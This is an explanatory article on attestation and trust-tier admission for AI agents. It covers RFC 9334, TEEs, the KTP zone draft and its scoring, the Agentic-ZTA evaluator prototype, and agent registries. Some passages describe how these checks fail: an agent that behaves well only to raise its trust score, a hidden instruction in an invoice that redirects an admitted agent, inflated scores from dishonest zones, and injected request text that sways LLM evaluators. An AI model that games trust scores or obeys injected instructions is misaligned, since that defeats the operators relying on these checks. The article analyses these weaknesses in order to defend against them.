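# Trust tiers for AI systems entering restricted computing zones: how attestation requirements are set and enforced

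## What attestation proves and what a zone can ask for

A trust tier is a class that determines what an AI system may enter or do. Some owners of networks, computing clusters and online services use tiers to control admission to zones, which are bounded parts of a network, cluster or organisation with their own admission rules. They usually base a system's tier on attestation, which is signed evidence about the system's identity, software, hardware or conduct that another party can check. Before attestation was applied to AI, network operators wanted it to keep machines with vulnerable or tampered software away from the rest of their equipment. Most of the rules that extend it to AI systems are still drafts, prototypes or simulations.

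In an invented example, an accounting firm runs an AI agent to settle a hospital's unpaid invoices. The agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. It needs to enter four zones on the hospital's side, each with a gateway, the control point that admits, limits or refuses an entrant.

The patient-records cluster requires attestation. Its gateway sends a challenge, passes on the signed evidence it receives for checking, and opens only if the check succeeds. An agent on a server that cannot produce evidence is refused, even if its task is urgent. The billing network recommends attestation. Its gateway sends the same challenge, but under a written exception from the hospital, agents from firms with older servers may read invoices without evidence until the end of the year, though they may not change them.

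Attestation is optional at the supplier portal. The accounting agent presents its evidence and gets a higher query limit, while an agent without evidence is admitted at the lower limit. The public price list has no attestation rule. Its gateway applies the same rate limit to everybody and has no software for reading evidence, so the agent's proof is useless there. The agent is the same at all four gateways, but each zone sets its own attestation requirement.

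### How a check runs

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the vocabulary for such checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. Its status is "Informational", so it is not on the standards track, and it does not require anyone to attest anything. The document defines three main roles. The attester gives evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgement. In the example, the attester is the machine that runs the agent, the verifier is a checking service that the hospital trusts, and the relying party is the gateway.

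1. **Challenge.** The gateway obtains a nonce, a random number that the attester cannot predict, from the verifier and passes it to the agent's machine.
2. **Measurement.** A protected part of the machine, the attesting environment, reads the state of the part that does the work, the target environment. A typical measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that comes out different if anyone alters the file. Measuring often starts at power-on: read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure the application.
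3. **Signature.** The attesting environment signs the measurements together with the nonce. The target environment must have no access to the signing key, or it could forge evidence about itself.
4. **Comparison.** The gateway forwards the evidence, unread, to the verifier. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature, usually with a manufacturer's certificate that vouches for the key, and compares the measurements with reference values, the approved measurements. The rule may demand an exact match, a value within a range or membership of a list.
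5. **Verdict.** The verifier signs a result, which can be a plain yes or no or a longer set of facts.
6. **Decision.** The gateway applies its own policy to the result and admits, limits or refuses the agent. Until a good result arrives, it treats the agent as non-compliant.

A zone applies its requirement level only when deciding whether to admit a system. A good attestation verdict does not guarantee admission. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

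They call this order of events the background-check model, after the employer who contacts an applicant's former employers. In their passport model, the attester goes to the verifier first, keeps the signed result and shows it to one relying party after another. That would suit an agent with several zones to visit, but each later gateway relies on an older check. If the verifier is down, an agent without a stored result cannot get one, and a zone that requires attestation then shuts that agent out even if it is sound.

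The age of a check matters because of freshness, the proof that evidence describes the system now and is not an old copy replayed. The nonce supplies part of that proof. The verifier records when it sent the nonce and when it reached its verdict, and requires

time of verdict − time of sending the nonce < threshold.

This shows that the signature is recent. The measurement under the signature may be much older, since a machine can measure its kernel at start-up and store the value. A verifier that trusts the machine to report the measurement's age can add it:

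(time of verdict − time of sending the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measuring) < threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60 seconds, the exchange takes 2 seconds and the machine last started nine days ago. Counting only the nonce exchange, the total is 2 seconds and the agent passes. Adding the age of the kernel measurement, taken at startup, brings the total to 777,602 seconds, and the agent fails. Signed timestamps can replace nonces, but they need a trustworthy clock, which much protected hardware lacks.

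Fresh evidence can go out of date a moment later. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out that a workload that starts clean can later load unauthorised code or begin to leak data, and they propose repeating the check for as long as the workload runs. Their paper, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, is a public review draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies.

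### Protected hardware and short-lived credentials

The signature is worth no more than the isolation of the key behind it. In proposals for AI systems that isolation usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host cannot read and whose state the chip can sign. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the mechanism: a memory encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. (RAND also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, in the sense of documents for reviewers and regulators. That is a looser meaning than the one here.)

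TEEs differ in how much they enclose. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six. Intel's SGX protects selected components of an application, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which holds a large model's weights while the model runs. The attestation signature covers nothing outside the enclosure. Forough and colleagues judge several of these products mature enough for targeted use, but find no established framework that combines them across everything an agent does.

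Workload identities are easier to deploy and more widely used. They are short-lived credentials that an issuing service gives to running programs, not to people. SPIFFE is a specification for these credentials, and SPIRE is software that issues them after checking properties of the requesting program. Each copy of an agent can hold its own credential. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, rate workload identity the most mature option for authenticating agents, but with one large reservation: it "authenticates the container and not the content".

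Spina and colleagues use a stricter framework, in which the credential does not count as attestation because SPIRE's built-in checks cover platform metadata and scheduling, not measurements signed by hardware. Their framework does let an operator configure SPIRE to issue credentials only to machines that have already passed a hardware check. A zone owner who accepts a workload identity therefore has to find out what the issuer checked.

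### What an agent can prove about itself

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the person or organisation that delegated the task. A zone owner can ask about these four identities, the underlying hardware and the record of earlier behaviour.

| Subject | Usual evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Host and chip | Report signed by the processor, and one by each GPU | What the software will do |
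| Program and container | Hashes of the start-up files and the container image | That the approved version has no flaws, and that nothing changed after measurement |
| Model weights | Hash of the weight files | How the model behaves, and what data shaped it |
| System prompt and tools | Hash of the prompt, list of permitted tools | What the model reads later, and what the tools return |
| Operator's identity | Token or certificate that leads back to a person or company | That the operator wanted this particular action |
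| Past conduct | Signed record from an earlier zone or a monitor | Future conduct, and the honesty of whoever signed |

Evidence about the chip is the strongest of these, but someone still has to vouch for the chip. The certificate chain may end at the chip maker's public root. A cloud provider may instead check the chip's report and issue its own token, in which case the hospital trusts both the cloud provider and the chip maker. Or the chip maker may run the checking service itself. Spina and colleagues want every piece of evidence labeled with the arrangement that applies, because one machine can use several, but they do not rank the arrangements. They also derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, so that nobody can attach a report from a sound GPU to a different machine.

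A hash of model weights identifies the file exactly, but it isn't very informative about the model's behavior. The same weights can give different outputs for the same input, and two deployments of them can behave differently in context, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about agents in general, and place most identity-related weaknesses above the weights, in the prompt, the credentials and the tools. For example, an invoice with an instruction hidden in its text could redirect an accounting agent an hour after the zone admits it. Every hash would still match, because the weights and the stored system prompt would be unchanged.

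A more basic problem with evidence about the operator is that many organisations do not give their agents separate identities. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat them as independent holders of an identity. A shared key may identify the accounting firm, but not which of its agents is using the key. Tracing authority is even harder when an agent hands part of its task to another agent, because no deployed standard verifies a delegation chain with several links. Past conduct is the only row of the table that concerns behaviour directly, and its signed form, behavioural attestation, requires someone who can observe the agent.

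All of this requires the thing being measured to be on the agent's machine, and the model often is not. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model company's servers and act on the reply. If the accounting agent works this way, its TEE can prove which program is running and which address that program should call, but nothing about the weights on those servers, because an attesting environment has to reach the memory or files that it measures. Birkholz and colleagues define an attester as a single entity that contains both the measuring part and the measured part. Forough and colleagues likewise place external interfaces and tools outside an agent's attested boundary.

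To solve this, the hospital needs the model company to run an attesting environment beside the weights and share the evidence; a better gateway would not be enough. RFC 9334 describes a pattern for this, the composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from other attesters, over a network if necessary, and sends it all to the verifier. But the verifier would also need a reference value, and if the model's weights are secret, that value would normally come from the model company too. A match would show that the company is serving the model it registered, so the verifier could detect a silent swap, but the hospital still could not examine the model. If the company only signs a statement naming the model, the signature proves only that the company made the statement. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results,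 provide even less assurance. Otsuka and colleagues note that they offer no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

### Required, recommended, optional, absent

A zone's owner also has to decide how binding each attestation requirement should be. Drafts in this field mostly take their terms for this from *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but that whoever does so must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY marks an item as optional. Bradner defined these terms for engineers who implement protocols, so they need some adapting before they apply to a gateway.

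A gateway can easily enforce a *required* attestation by refusing entry to any system without acceptable evidence. A *recommended* one is harder to enforce, because the gateway is a program and cannot judge a reason for an exception that its rules don't cover. Someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions to allow and write them as rules, as the hospital did for firms with older servers. Otherwise, the gateway's programmer ends up choosing whether to treat the recommendation as required or optional, possibly without noticing.

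When a feature is *optional*, Bradner requires an implementation that includes it to work with one that does not, except for what the feature provides. The supplier portal may therefore withhold the higher query limit from an agent without evidence, but may not turn the agent away. *Absent* has no keyword because a specification expresses it by not mentioning evidence. Unlike under *optional*, presenting evidence gains the entrant nothing.

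Labels do not always distinguish optional attestation from no attestation. *KTP-Zones* (Perkins, 2025) grades zones by colour and gives "None required" as the entry rule for Green Zones. It is a version 0.1 draft from the New Mexico Cyber Intelligence & Threat Response Alliance and has not been submitted to the IETF. Attestation is optional in Green Zones, because a Green gateway honours a Trust Proof, the draft's signed credential, if an agent presents one. Attestation is absent only in what Perkins calls the Wild, the internet as it exists today.

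Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, restricted the keywords' special meanings to their capitalised forms, and added that a rule can bind without using the keywords at all. A lower-case "must" in a hospital's access policy may therefore be binding. Bradner notes that the status of a document modifies the force of its words, so a capitalised MUST in a draft that no one has adopted binds no one.

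### Duties of the entrant and duties of the operator

The drafts also tend to put the agent's obligations and the zone operator's in one list. Perkins gives nine requirements for a Blue Zone, the second strictest colour. The agent must have a trust score, a number that summarises its record, of at least 50. The operator must build sensors that monitor the zone's conditions, a signing service for credentials and a tamper-resistant log. Renewing the credential within 10 seconds requires work from both. A separate list of entry requirements follows, and it is the better guide to what an agent faces at the gateway.

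The mixture can mislead a reader about the requirement level. In the same draft, the log is required in Blue Zones, recommended in Cyan Zones and optional in Green Zones, but these levels apply to the operator's record-keeping, not to attestation. Perkins requires either a valid Trust Proof or a basic identity check for entry to a Cyan Zone, even though the log there is only recommended. Readers can sort most items in such lists by asking who has to fix the problem if an item is missing.

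RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) separates the roles more clearly and shows how much the operator's side must do even when the entrant does all the attesting. The operator's side must write the verifier's policy for judging evidence and the gateway's policy for acting on results. It must also protect the stored keys and reference values, because an attacker who can alter them can get any agent approved. Evidence needs careful handling too, since it can reveal that a machine runs weak firmware and so help an attacker target it. The RFC therefore allows an attester to require that the verifier prove its own trustworthiness before the attester shares any sensitive evidence.

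Reference values also go out of date. If the accounting firm patches its container on Monday and the hospital's verifier still holds Friday's hash, the records gateway will refuse an agent that is safer than the one it admitted last week. The agent has attested as required, so the hospital and whoever supplies its reference values are responsible for updating the hash.

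## Admission by trust score: the Blue Zones draft and a tested zone threshold

A zone owner can assess an agent's record by reducing it to a trust score and setting a minimum score for each zone. The Kinetic Trust Protocol (KTP) would do this across whole networks. Its zone rules are in *KTP-Zones*, the colour-coded draft that Chris Perkins wrote for the New Mexico Cyber Intelligence & Threat Response Alliance (NMCITRA). Their web page labels the rules "Stable", but they are still a draft, and NMCITRA's papers on zones, scoring and conformance report no working zone.

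### How KTP scores an agent

Every agent has a base score from 0 to 100, which stands for its record. NMCITRA's *KTP-Core*, the protocol's foundation document, calculates it as

base score = 0.70 × resilience + 0.20 × lineage + 0.10 × sponsor's contribution.

An agent gains resilience from transactions it completed while the system around it was in trouble. Lineage adds 15 points for each generation (KTP's measure of an agent's maturity), up to 100. A sponsor is another agent that vouches for this one, and it contributes its own base score multiplied by the share of that score it stakes.

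Several caps then apply. Agents of generations 0 to 2 cannot score above 40, and those of generations 3 to 5 cannot score above 70. A score above 50 requires at least 1,000 transactions, and a score above 70 requires at least 10,000. An agent that has never worked under stress cannot score above 60, however long and clean its record.

The base score decides admission. Once the agent is inside, a second number limits each action:

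effective score = base score × (1 − stress).

Stress runs from 0 to 1 and comes from sensors in the zone. Every action has a risk value from 0 to 100, and the agent may perform it only if the risk is no higher than its effective score. In one worked example in the NMCITRA core specification, an agent with a base score of 95 tries to push an update to a stadium's ticketing system, an action with a risk of 50. Five minutes before kickoff, with the stands full and the network busy, stress is 0.654 and the effective score is about 33, so the update fails, and no manager can override the result. In a maintenance window, stress is 0.094 and the effective score is about 86, so the update goes through.

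The gateway checks only the base score, so an agent can be admitted to a zone but be unable to do much there. NMCITRA's *KTP-Conformance*, which defines what an implementation must do, assigns agents with an effective score below 50 to a tier called Hibernation. A Blue Zone admits agents with a base score of 50 or more, but stress of only 0.05 gives an agent with a base score of 50 an effective score of 47.5, which puts it in Hibernation.

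### The five zones

The table combines the entry rules in *KTP-Zones* with the comparison in NMCITRA's *Blue Zones*, a guide for zone operators. A Trust Proof is a signed token that contains the agent's current score. The zone's Trust Oracle is the service that calculates scores and signs these tokens.

| Zone | Proof at entry | Minimum base score | History check | Proof refresh | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
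| Deep Blue | Trust Proof from a federated zone | 70 | Last 1,000 transactions | Under 1 second | Required |
| Blue | Trust Proof from a federated zone, or a sponsor | 50, or a sponsor | Sample | Within 10 seconds | Required |
| Cyan | Trust Proof, or a basic identity check | 30, or a sponsor | Last transaction | Within 30 seconds | Recommended |
| Green | None, but the gateway honours a Trust Proof | None | None | No rule | Optional |
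| Wild | None | None | None | None | None |

Zones are federated when they have agreed to accept each other's proofs. The draft suggests Deep Blue for nuclear facility controls and hospital data, Blue for business software, Cyan for public programming interfaces, and Green for ordinary websites.

Deep Blue's minimum score of 70 implicitly excludes agents that have worked only in quiet, well-run networks, even if they have served faultlessly for years. Agents with no experience of stress can score at most 60, and NMCITRA counts only work done when zone-wide stress exceeded 0.5 as such experience. The cap is meant to make a good score hard to fake, since an agent cannot easily arrange a crisis for an entire zone, but it also makes admission depend on where the agent happened to work.

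### Entry in order

When an agent presents a Trust Proof, the gateway works through six steps in *KTP-Zones*.

1. **Signature.** The gateway checks the signature against the keys of its own Oracle and those of federated zones.
2. **Expiry.** It rejects an expired proof, but allows 5 seconds for clocks that disagree.
3. **Veto.** It reads a flag called Soul, which the Oracle sets to 1 when a law, a treaty or a community's rights over its own data forbid what the agent wants to do. A 1 means refusal at any score.
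4. **Score.** It compares the base score with the zone's minimum. An agent that falls short may get the offer of a sponsor or of quarantine.
5. **History.** If the zone requires it, the gateway asks the agent's previous zone to verify the chain of signed transactions and looks for breaks.
6. **Local proof.** The zone's own Oracle signs a new Trust Proof, with the base score adjusted for where the agent came from.

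In RFC 9334's terms, the Oracle is the verifier and the gateway is the relying party. The arrangement resembles that standard's passport model, except that a Trust Proof lasts only seconds. NMCITRA's core specification limits a proof to 10 seconds, which the 5-second clock allowance can extend to 15. In Deep Blue, agents must renew their proofs in under a second, so the same allowance undoes most of the effect of the stricter limit.

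The 10-second limit also conflicts with the Cyan rule. An agent that refreshes every 30 seconds, as that rule permits, would hold an expired proof for 20 seconds of each cycle. NMCITRA's conformance document gives yet another set of maximum lifetimes: 60 seconds for basic implementations, 30 for standard ones and 10 for full ones.

### Translating a score between zones

A score earned in a lax zone should count for less in a strict one, so the receiving zone multiplies it by a trust factor:

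local base score = outside base score × trust factor.

In the *KTP-Zones* example, an agent with a score of 45 moves from a Cyan zone to a Blue one. The Blue gateway multiplies scores from that Cyan zone by 0.8, so the agent arrives with 36. Blue requires 50, so the agent needs a sponsor or must go into quarantine.

Dividing the zone's minimum by the factor gives the outside score that an agent would need.

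| Where the agent comes from | Trust factor | Needed for Blue | Needed for Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trusted zone | 1.0 | 50 | 70 |
| Cyan zone in the example | 0.8 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Unknown zone | 0.5 | 100 | 140 |

The formal schema in NMCITRA's core specification caps the base score at 100. An agent from an unknown zone can therefore never reach Deep Blue on its score, and Deep Blue does not admit sponsored agents. To enter Blue, the agent would need the full 100, which is probably impossible under the scoring formula. An agent without a sponsor gets no points from the formula's third term, so it can score at most 90, with 70 points for resilience and 20 for lineage. This assumes that resilience is also capped at 100, since the formula does not define its range. The same arithmetic rules out the stadium agent's base score of 95.

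A gateway seems unlikely ever to use the factor for unknown zones, because the first entry step accepts signatures only from the gateway's own Oracle and federated ones. But a zone that joins a federation under an existing member's sponsorship starts with a factor of 0.5, and its agents face the bottom row of the table until the other zones raise it.

A more serious problem is that the draft gives two orders of operations, so two gateways could both follow it and treat the same agent differently. In the formula, the gateway applies the factor before comparing the result with the minimum, but in the six steps it compares at step 4 and applies the factor at step 6. The draft's example doesn't show the difference because its score of 45 is below the minimum of 50 even before the discount. Under the formula, an agent with a score of 55 from the same Cyan zone would have a local score of 44, and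 the gateway would turn it away. Under the six steps, the agent would pass with 55 and then receive a local proof for 44, which is below the minimum of the zone it has just entered.

### Sponsors, quarantine and exit records

An agent that lacks the trust score required for a Blue Zone can ask a resident agent to sponsor it. The sponsor reviews the newcomer's history and purpose, then signs a bond. In the sample bond in *KTP-Zones*, the sponsor stakes 15% of its trust for 24 hours. The newcomer may access one set of data, but it may not access the administration pages or take any action with a risk above 60.

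Sponsorship adds very little to the newcomer's score. If a sponsor with a base score of 80 stakes 15%, it contributes 12, which the formula weights by a tenth, so the newcomer gains 1.2 points. The bond mainly exempts the newcomer from the minimum. The newcomer enters as "Tethered", the term for generations 0 to 2. If the usual cap for those generations applies, its score cannot exceed 40, and the sample bond's limit of 60 would have no effect. The zone's own requirements also call for generation 3 or later, which the draft does not reconcile with admitting tethered newcomers.

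A zone can choose to offer quarantine to an agent that falls short of the rules but shows no sign of malice. The agent operates under observation and starts with an effective score of 20, enough to read public and internal data on the standard risk scale. As it completes low-risk actions, the Oracle signs attestations that raise its base score, and the agent leaves quarantine when it reaches the zone's minimum. This could take a young agent a long time. Scores for generations 0 to 2 are capped at 40 and Blue starts at 50, so such an agent must advance at least one generation before good conduct can get it out of quarantine.

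When an agent leaves a zone, the zone should issue an exit attestation, a signed summary of what the agent did there. This is a form of behavioural attestation. The sample attestation covers eight hours and 4,721 actions, 12 of which the zone blocked, and rates the agent's behaviour "excellent". The agent shows the exit attestation and its Trust Proof at the next gateway.

### The founding ceremony

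Agents in a new zone need proofs from a trusted Oracle, but an Oracle earns trust through a record of operation, which it cannot build until somebody trusts it. *KTP-Zones* addresses this by having a group of human trustees establish the zone in a formal ceremony. The group should preferably have seven members, with any five able to act. Each trustee must first prove their identity in person, with documents and biometrics, to an accredited provider. No organisation may control more than two trustees, and the group must include an independent technical expert and an expert in law or governance.

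An outside auditor inspects the hardware and checks that the software's hashes match published values. The trustees then generate the zone's root key on equipment with no network connection and split it into shares stored in different places. A quorum of trustees signs and publishes a founding record, the "genesis block".

During the first 24 hours, only the trustees may operate in the zone, and they can approve at most ten agents. These agents start with a granted base score of 50, the Blue minimum. The documents also disagree here, because new agents should be capped at 40. From day 8, agents with enough history can sponsor others. From day 31, the trustees can only recover keys, dissolve the zone or shut it down in an emergency. If somebody compromises the founding, the trustees can revoke it, but then every proof becomes invalid and every agent starts again from zero.

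These rules require reference values only during the ceremony, and only the operator's infrastructure has to match them, not the agents that later enter it.

### Testing the draft against itself

Only Deep Blue requires a Trust Proof, although the colours suggest a steady decline in strictness. In Blue, a sponsor can replace both the proof and the score, but a basic history check and the Soul veto remain. The sponsor, a resident agent, then makes part of the gateway's decision, so one careless sponsor can lower the zone's admission standard. Cyan is looser still. A "basic identity verification", which the draft does not define, can replace the proof, and the minimum score of 30 appears among the zone's requirements but not in its entry list. If a gateway follows the entry list, an agent that has identified itself needs no score, and attestation is closer to optional than to required on the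 scale of requirement levels.

*KTP-Zones* lists false exit attestations as a risk, since a dishonest zone can give a bad agent a good record with a valid signature. The paper proposes discounting scores from other zones, checking signatures, watching for odd patterns and expelling zones that misbehave. A dishonest zone can offset the discount by inflating the score. A Cyan zone with a factor of 0.8 can report a score of 100 for its agent, which arrives with 80 and clears the Deep Blue minimum, while an honest agent with 85 from the same zone arrives with 68 and does not. Even a new federation member with a factor of 0.5 can get an agent into Blue by claiming 100. The history check is of limited help because the gateway queries the zone that may be lying. Pattern-watching and expulsion can work, but mostly after the agent is inside.

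*KTP-Zones* and NMCITRA's guide for operators also use different scales. *KTP-Zones* gives the minimums as 70, 50 and 30, while the guide gives them as 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The guide also mixes the two scales, since its sample network record advertises a minimum of 50 and its sample web response advertises 0.50 for the same zone. A gateway that scores agents out of 100 and loads 0.50 as its minimum would admit practically every agent with a score, and one that scores out of 1 and loads 50 would refuse them all. The guide also translates the effective score between zones, while *KTP-Zones* translates the base score.

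The largest gap concerns hardware. According to the overview in *KTP-Zones*, the processor or TEE in a Deep Blue Zone will "physically refuse to execute the instruction" if an agent exceeds its limits. But the entry rules for Deep Blue require only a Trust Proof, a score, a history and a clear Soul flag, and an agent can satisfy all of them without any evidence about its chip, program or model weights. The conformance document, NMCITRA, has the same mismatch. Its summary lists "hardware enforcement" for the highest level, but its detailed requirements mention hardware only for storing the Oracle's keys and, as a recommendation, for speeding up cryptography. It is also unclear how a processor could enforce an agent's limits, since a TEE cannot detect that a given instruction is part of deleting a database, an action the protocol rates at 85.

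An operator could therefore replace the model behind a high-scoring agent, and the score would still reflect the old model until the new one had behaved differently for long enough to change the average.

### The author's own list of objections

Perkins (2025), in *KTP-Problems*, states objections as a sceptic would, answers each and grades the answer. The hospital problem bears most on admission. Sensor readings during a mass-casualty event resemble those of a cyberattack, with heavy traffic and unusual access, so stress rises and agents lose abilities when patients need them most. Perkins replies that hospitals can register emergency profiles in advance, which relax the thresholds for up to 24 hours, and can give patient care a low risk value. Perkins grades the technical problem "mitigated" and leaves the ethical one to people outside computer science.

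The sample values show why it is only mitigated. Reading a patient's record has a risk of 30 and changing a drug dose has a risk of 50, so an agent with a base score of 60 can no longer change doses once stress passes one sixth. A profile that somebody can switch on to loosen the limits is also hard to tell apart from the emergency override that the core specification forbids. Perkins asks who may declare an emergency and how to stop an attacker from declaring a false one, but answers neither question.

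On the charge that so much measurement would slow everything down, the reply is that the Oracle works out scores in the background and the gateway only checks a signature and compares two numbers. With 50 milliseconds for a full calculation, 10 for a conventional check and 0.5 for a KTP check, the system saves time from the sixth request onwards:

50 ÷ (10 − 0.5) ≈ 5.3.

Perkins grades this objection "solved", but "plausible" would be a fairer grade because the inputs are assumed typical values and, in the same pages, Perkins calls for engineers to benchmark the protocol in production.

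A third objection is that cloud companies hide their hardware from customers, so the sensors can measure only part of it. Perkins is more candid here, estimating that the stress calculation deserves about 34% confidence in a typical cloud and proposing to count poor visibility as a risk in itself. Perkins calls the problem "bounded", and a real fix would require cloud companies to sign statements about their machines.

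An attacker might raise the background noise over months until the system accepts it as normal. Perkins responds by limiting how fast the baseline may move and using five detection methods. If each method catches the attack 70% of the time, together they catch it 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of the time. An attacker might instead take over the Oracle. If there are five Oracle nodes, three of which must sign, and each has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 100,000. Both results hold only if the failures are independent. Nodes that run the same software can share a flaw, and detectors can all miss the same drift if they read the same sensors. Perkins claims only that both problems are "mitigated".

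Two further objections are graded "external", meaning that engineering cannot settle them. The first is that a large vendor could capture the protocol. Perkins responds with an open licence and a promised reference implementation. The second is that a court will not accept "the physics made me do it" from a company that programmed the physics. Perkins replies that the logs would at least supply evidence.

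An agent that knows how a trust score works can behave well just to raise its score. The core specification raises this objection, which is fundamental to any score. NMCITRA proposes randomly changing the weights by up to 10%, collecting reports from other agents, and having humans review a sample of trusted agents, from 0.1% in the middle tier to 10% in the highest. It concedes that none of these measures can distinguish perfect imitation from real trustworthiness. To a zone owner, a high score is therefore evidence that the agent has so far had a lot to lose by misbehaving. A patient attacker with one valuable target may accept that loss.

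### A zone threshold in working software

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) implements a zone threshold in working software and measures the quality of the resulting decisions. The software is a university prototype, tested in a simulated military coalition with five zones: two national tactical networks, a headquarters, a partner network and a shared data exchange. The entrants are simulated drones, vehicles and sensors, and the AI systems are the evaluators. They calculate a new score for every request, so entrants have no stored score.

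The design follows zero trust, the security principle that no request should get access merely because of where it comes from. A gateway intercepts the request, adds details of the session, device and certificate, and passes it to an orchestrating agent. The orchestrator chooses from eight evaluators, which are language-model agents with different instructions. Each looks up the most relevant rules in its own collection of policies and returns a recommendation to allow or deny, along with a trust score and its confidence in that score, both from 0 to 1.

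Three evaluators, for identity, certificates and threats, form the veto stage. If any of those called recommends denial, the gateway refuses the request at once and no one calculates a score. If none of them responds, the answer is also no. Only when every one that responded allows the request does the orchestrator call the other five, which cover device condition, data-access policy, compliance, security events and activity logs. A formula then merges all the scores, weighted by confidence:

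T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where s is an evaluator's score and c its confidence. The gateway admits the request if T is at least the threshold of the destination zone. Roy and colleagues give 0.70 as an example for a zone of low sensitivity and 0.85 for one of high sensitivity, so a request with T = 0.80 would get into the former and not into the latter.

In the first worked case, a drone with valid credentials asks to write to the shared exchange in a classified network, where the threshold is 0.85. Four evaluators, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, each give a score of 1.0, so the trust score T is 1.0 and the drone gets access. The system is supposed to repeat the evaluation every ten minutes and revoke access if T falls too low.

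Since every score was 1.0, the weights made no difference, and the case says little about the merging. Changing one number is more instructive. Suppose the data-access evaluator finds that the drone has no right to write there, and gives it 0 with the same confidence of 0.95. Then

T = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0) ÷ 3.30 ≈ 0.71.

The classified network would refuse the request, but a zone with a threshold of 0.70 would grant it, even though the permissions evaluator rated a rule violation as almost certain. This happens because the design leaves data-access policy out of the veto stage. An owner who adopted the design would do well to add that policy to the veto stage.

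In the second case, a drone used a copy of another drone's certificate. The certificate evaluator allowed the request because the certificate was genuine and in date. The identity evaluator detected that the certificate was already in use in another session and denied the request. (One passage of the paper attributes the detection to the certificate evaluator, but the results attribute it to the identity evaluator.) If the orchestrator had called only the certificate evaluator at the veto stage, the request would have reached the scoring stage.

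### What the experiment measured

For the main test, Roy and colleagues wrote 160 synthetic requests. Eighty qualified for access, with valid certificates, verified firmware and current patches. The other 80 had faults such as failed login checks, duplicate sessions, outdated patches or unknown firmware. As a baseline, the team wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules and ran them on the same requests.

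| | AI evaluators | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95.0% | 100% |
| Bad requests admitted | 3 of 80 | 0 |
| Good requests refused | 5 of 80 | 0 |
| Time for the cloned-certificate request | 45.67 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

The paper's breakdown of these results shows 78 bad requests and 82 good ones, but the design had 80 of each. The reported precision of 93.9% and recall of 96.3% fit 77 correct refusals and 75 correct admissions, so the most likely explanation is that two cells were swapped. There are eight errors either way. With so few cases, 3 of 80 bad requests admitted is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

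The rules' perfect result is unsurprising because the bad requests had the kinds of faults that the rules describe. Roy and colleagues accept that their system is less accurate here but argue that it is better at handling new threats, adapting to changed policies and explaining decisions to operators. That may be right, but the 160 requests contained no new kind of threat, so the experiment measured the AI evaluators' drawbacks without testing their main benefit.

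It also reveals little about the threshold. The drone with valid credentials scored 1.0, and the cloned certificate was vetoed and received no score. A load test repeated the first request 85 times (the paper gives a total of 90, but its batches of 5, 10, 20 and 50 add up to 85), and every request scored 1.0. The conclusion mentions a request that failed because its merged score was too low, but gives no figures for it. The results also don't separate refusals by veto from refusals by threshold. Vetoes may account for nearly all the refusals, in which case 0.70 and 0.85 could be replaced by quite different numbers without much effect on the accuracy.

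The system is still too slow for live use, as the team acknowledges. A request that went through both stages took 134 seconds, and the system handled about one request every two minutes. At that rate, it could re-examine only five or six open sessions in each ten-minute cycle, even if it accepted no new requests. All the evaluators shared one copy of the Llama 3.1 model on a machine without a graphics processor. Better hardware should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

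Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised evaluator could block access but never grant it alone, because admission needs the agreement of several. The shared model also weakens this claim, since all eight evaluators are the same model with different instructions, and an input that misleads one may mislead the rest. The orchestrator is another weak point because it selects the evaluators and issues the access token. Details of each request go straight into the evaluators' prompts, so an entrant that controls any of that text can try to sway the decision in its favor. The team did not test hidden instructions in requests or poisoned policy documents. It also did not measure whether repeated runs agree, except in the load test, where one compliant request always got the same answer.

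## Trust tiers in agent registries: AGTP and the Agent Name Service

KTP needs an Oracle in every zone, and the military-coalition prototype runs up to eight evaluators on each request. A zone owner can hand much of that work to a registry, an organisation that records agents, checks who runs them and publishes the result. Two current designs do this with three tiers each. In the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), an agent keeps its tier as it moves from zone to zone, whereas in the Agent Name Service (ANS), the tier is a label for the checks that one client made.

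*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) defines the AGTP tiers, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the other design. Both are individual internet drafts, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has neither endorsed them nor taken them into any of its publication streams. Chris Hood, who works for the company Nomotic, wrote the AGTP draft, now at version 03, dated 30 October 2026. The ANS draft has five authors, who come from the domain name seller GoDaddy, Cisco, the security foundation OWASP and a firm called DistributedApps.ai. Its expiry date was 15 October 2026.

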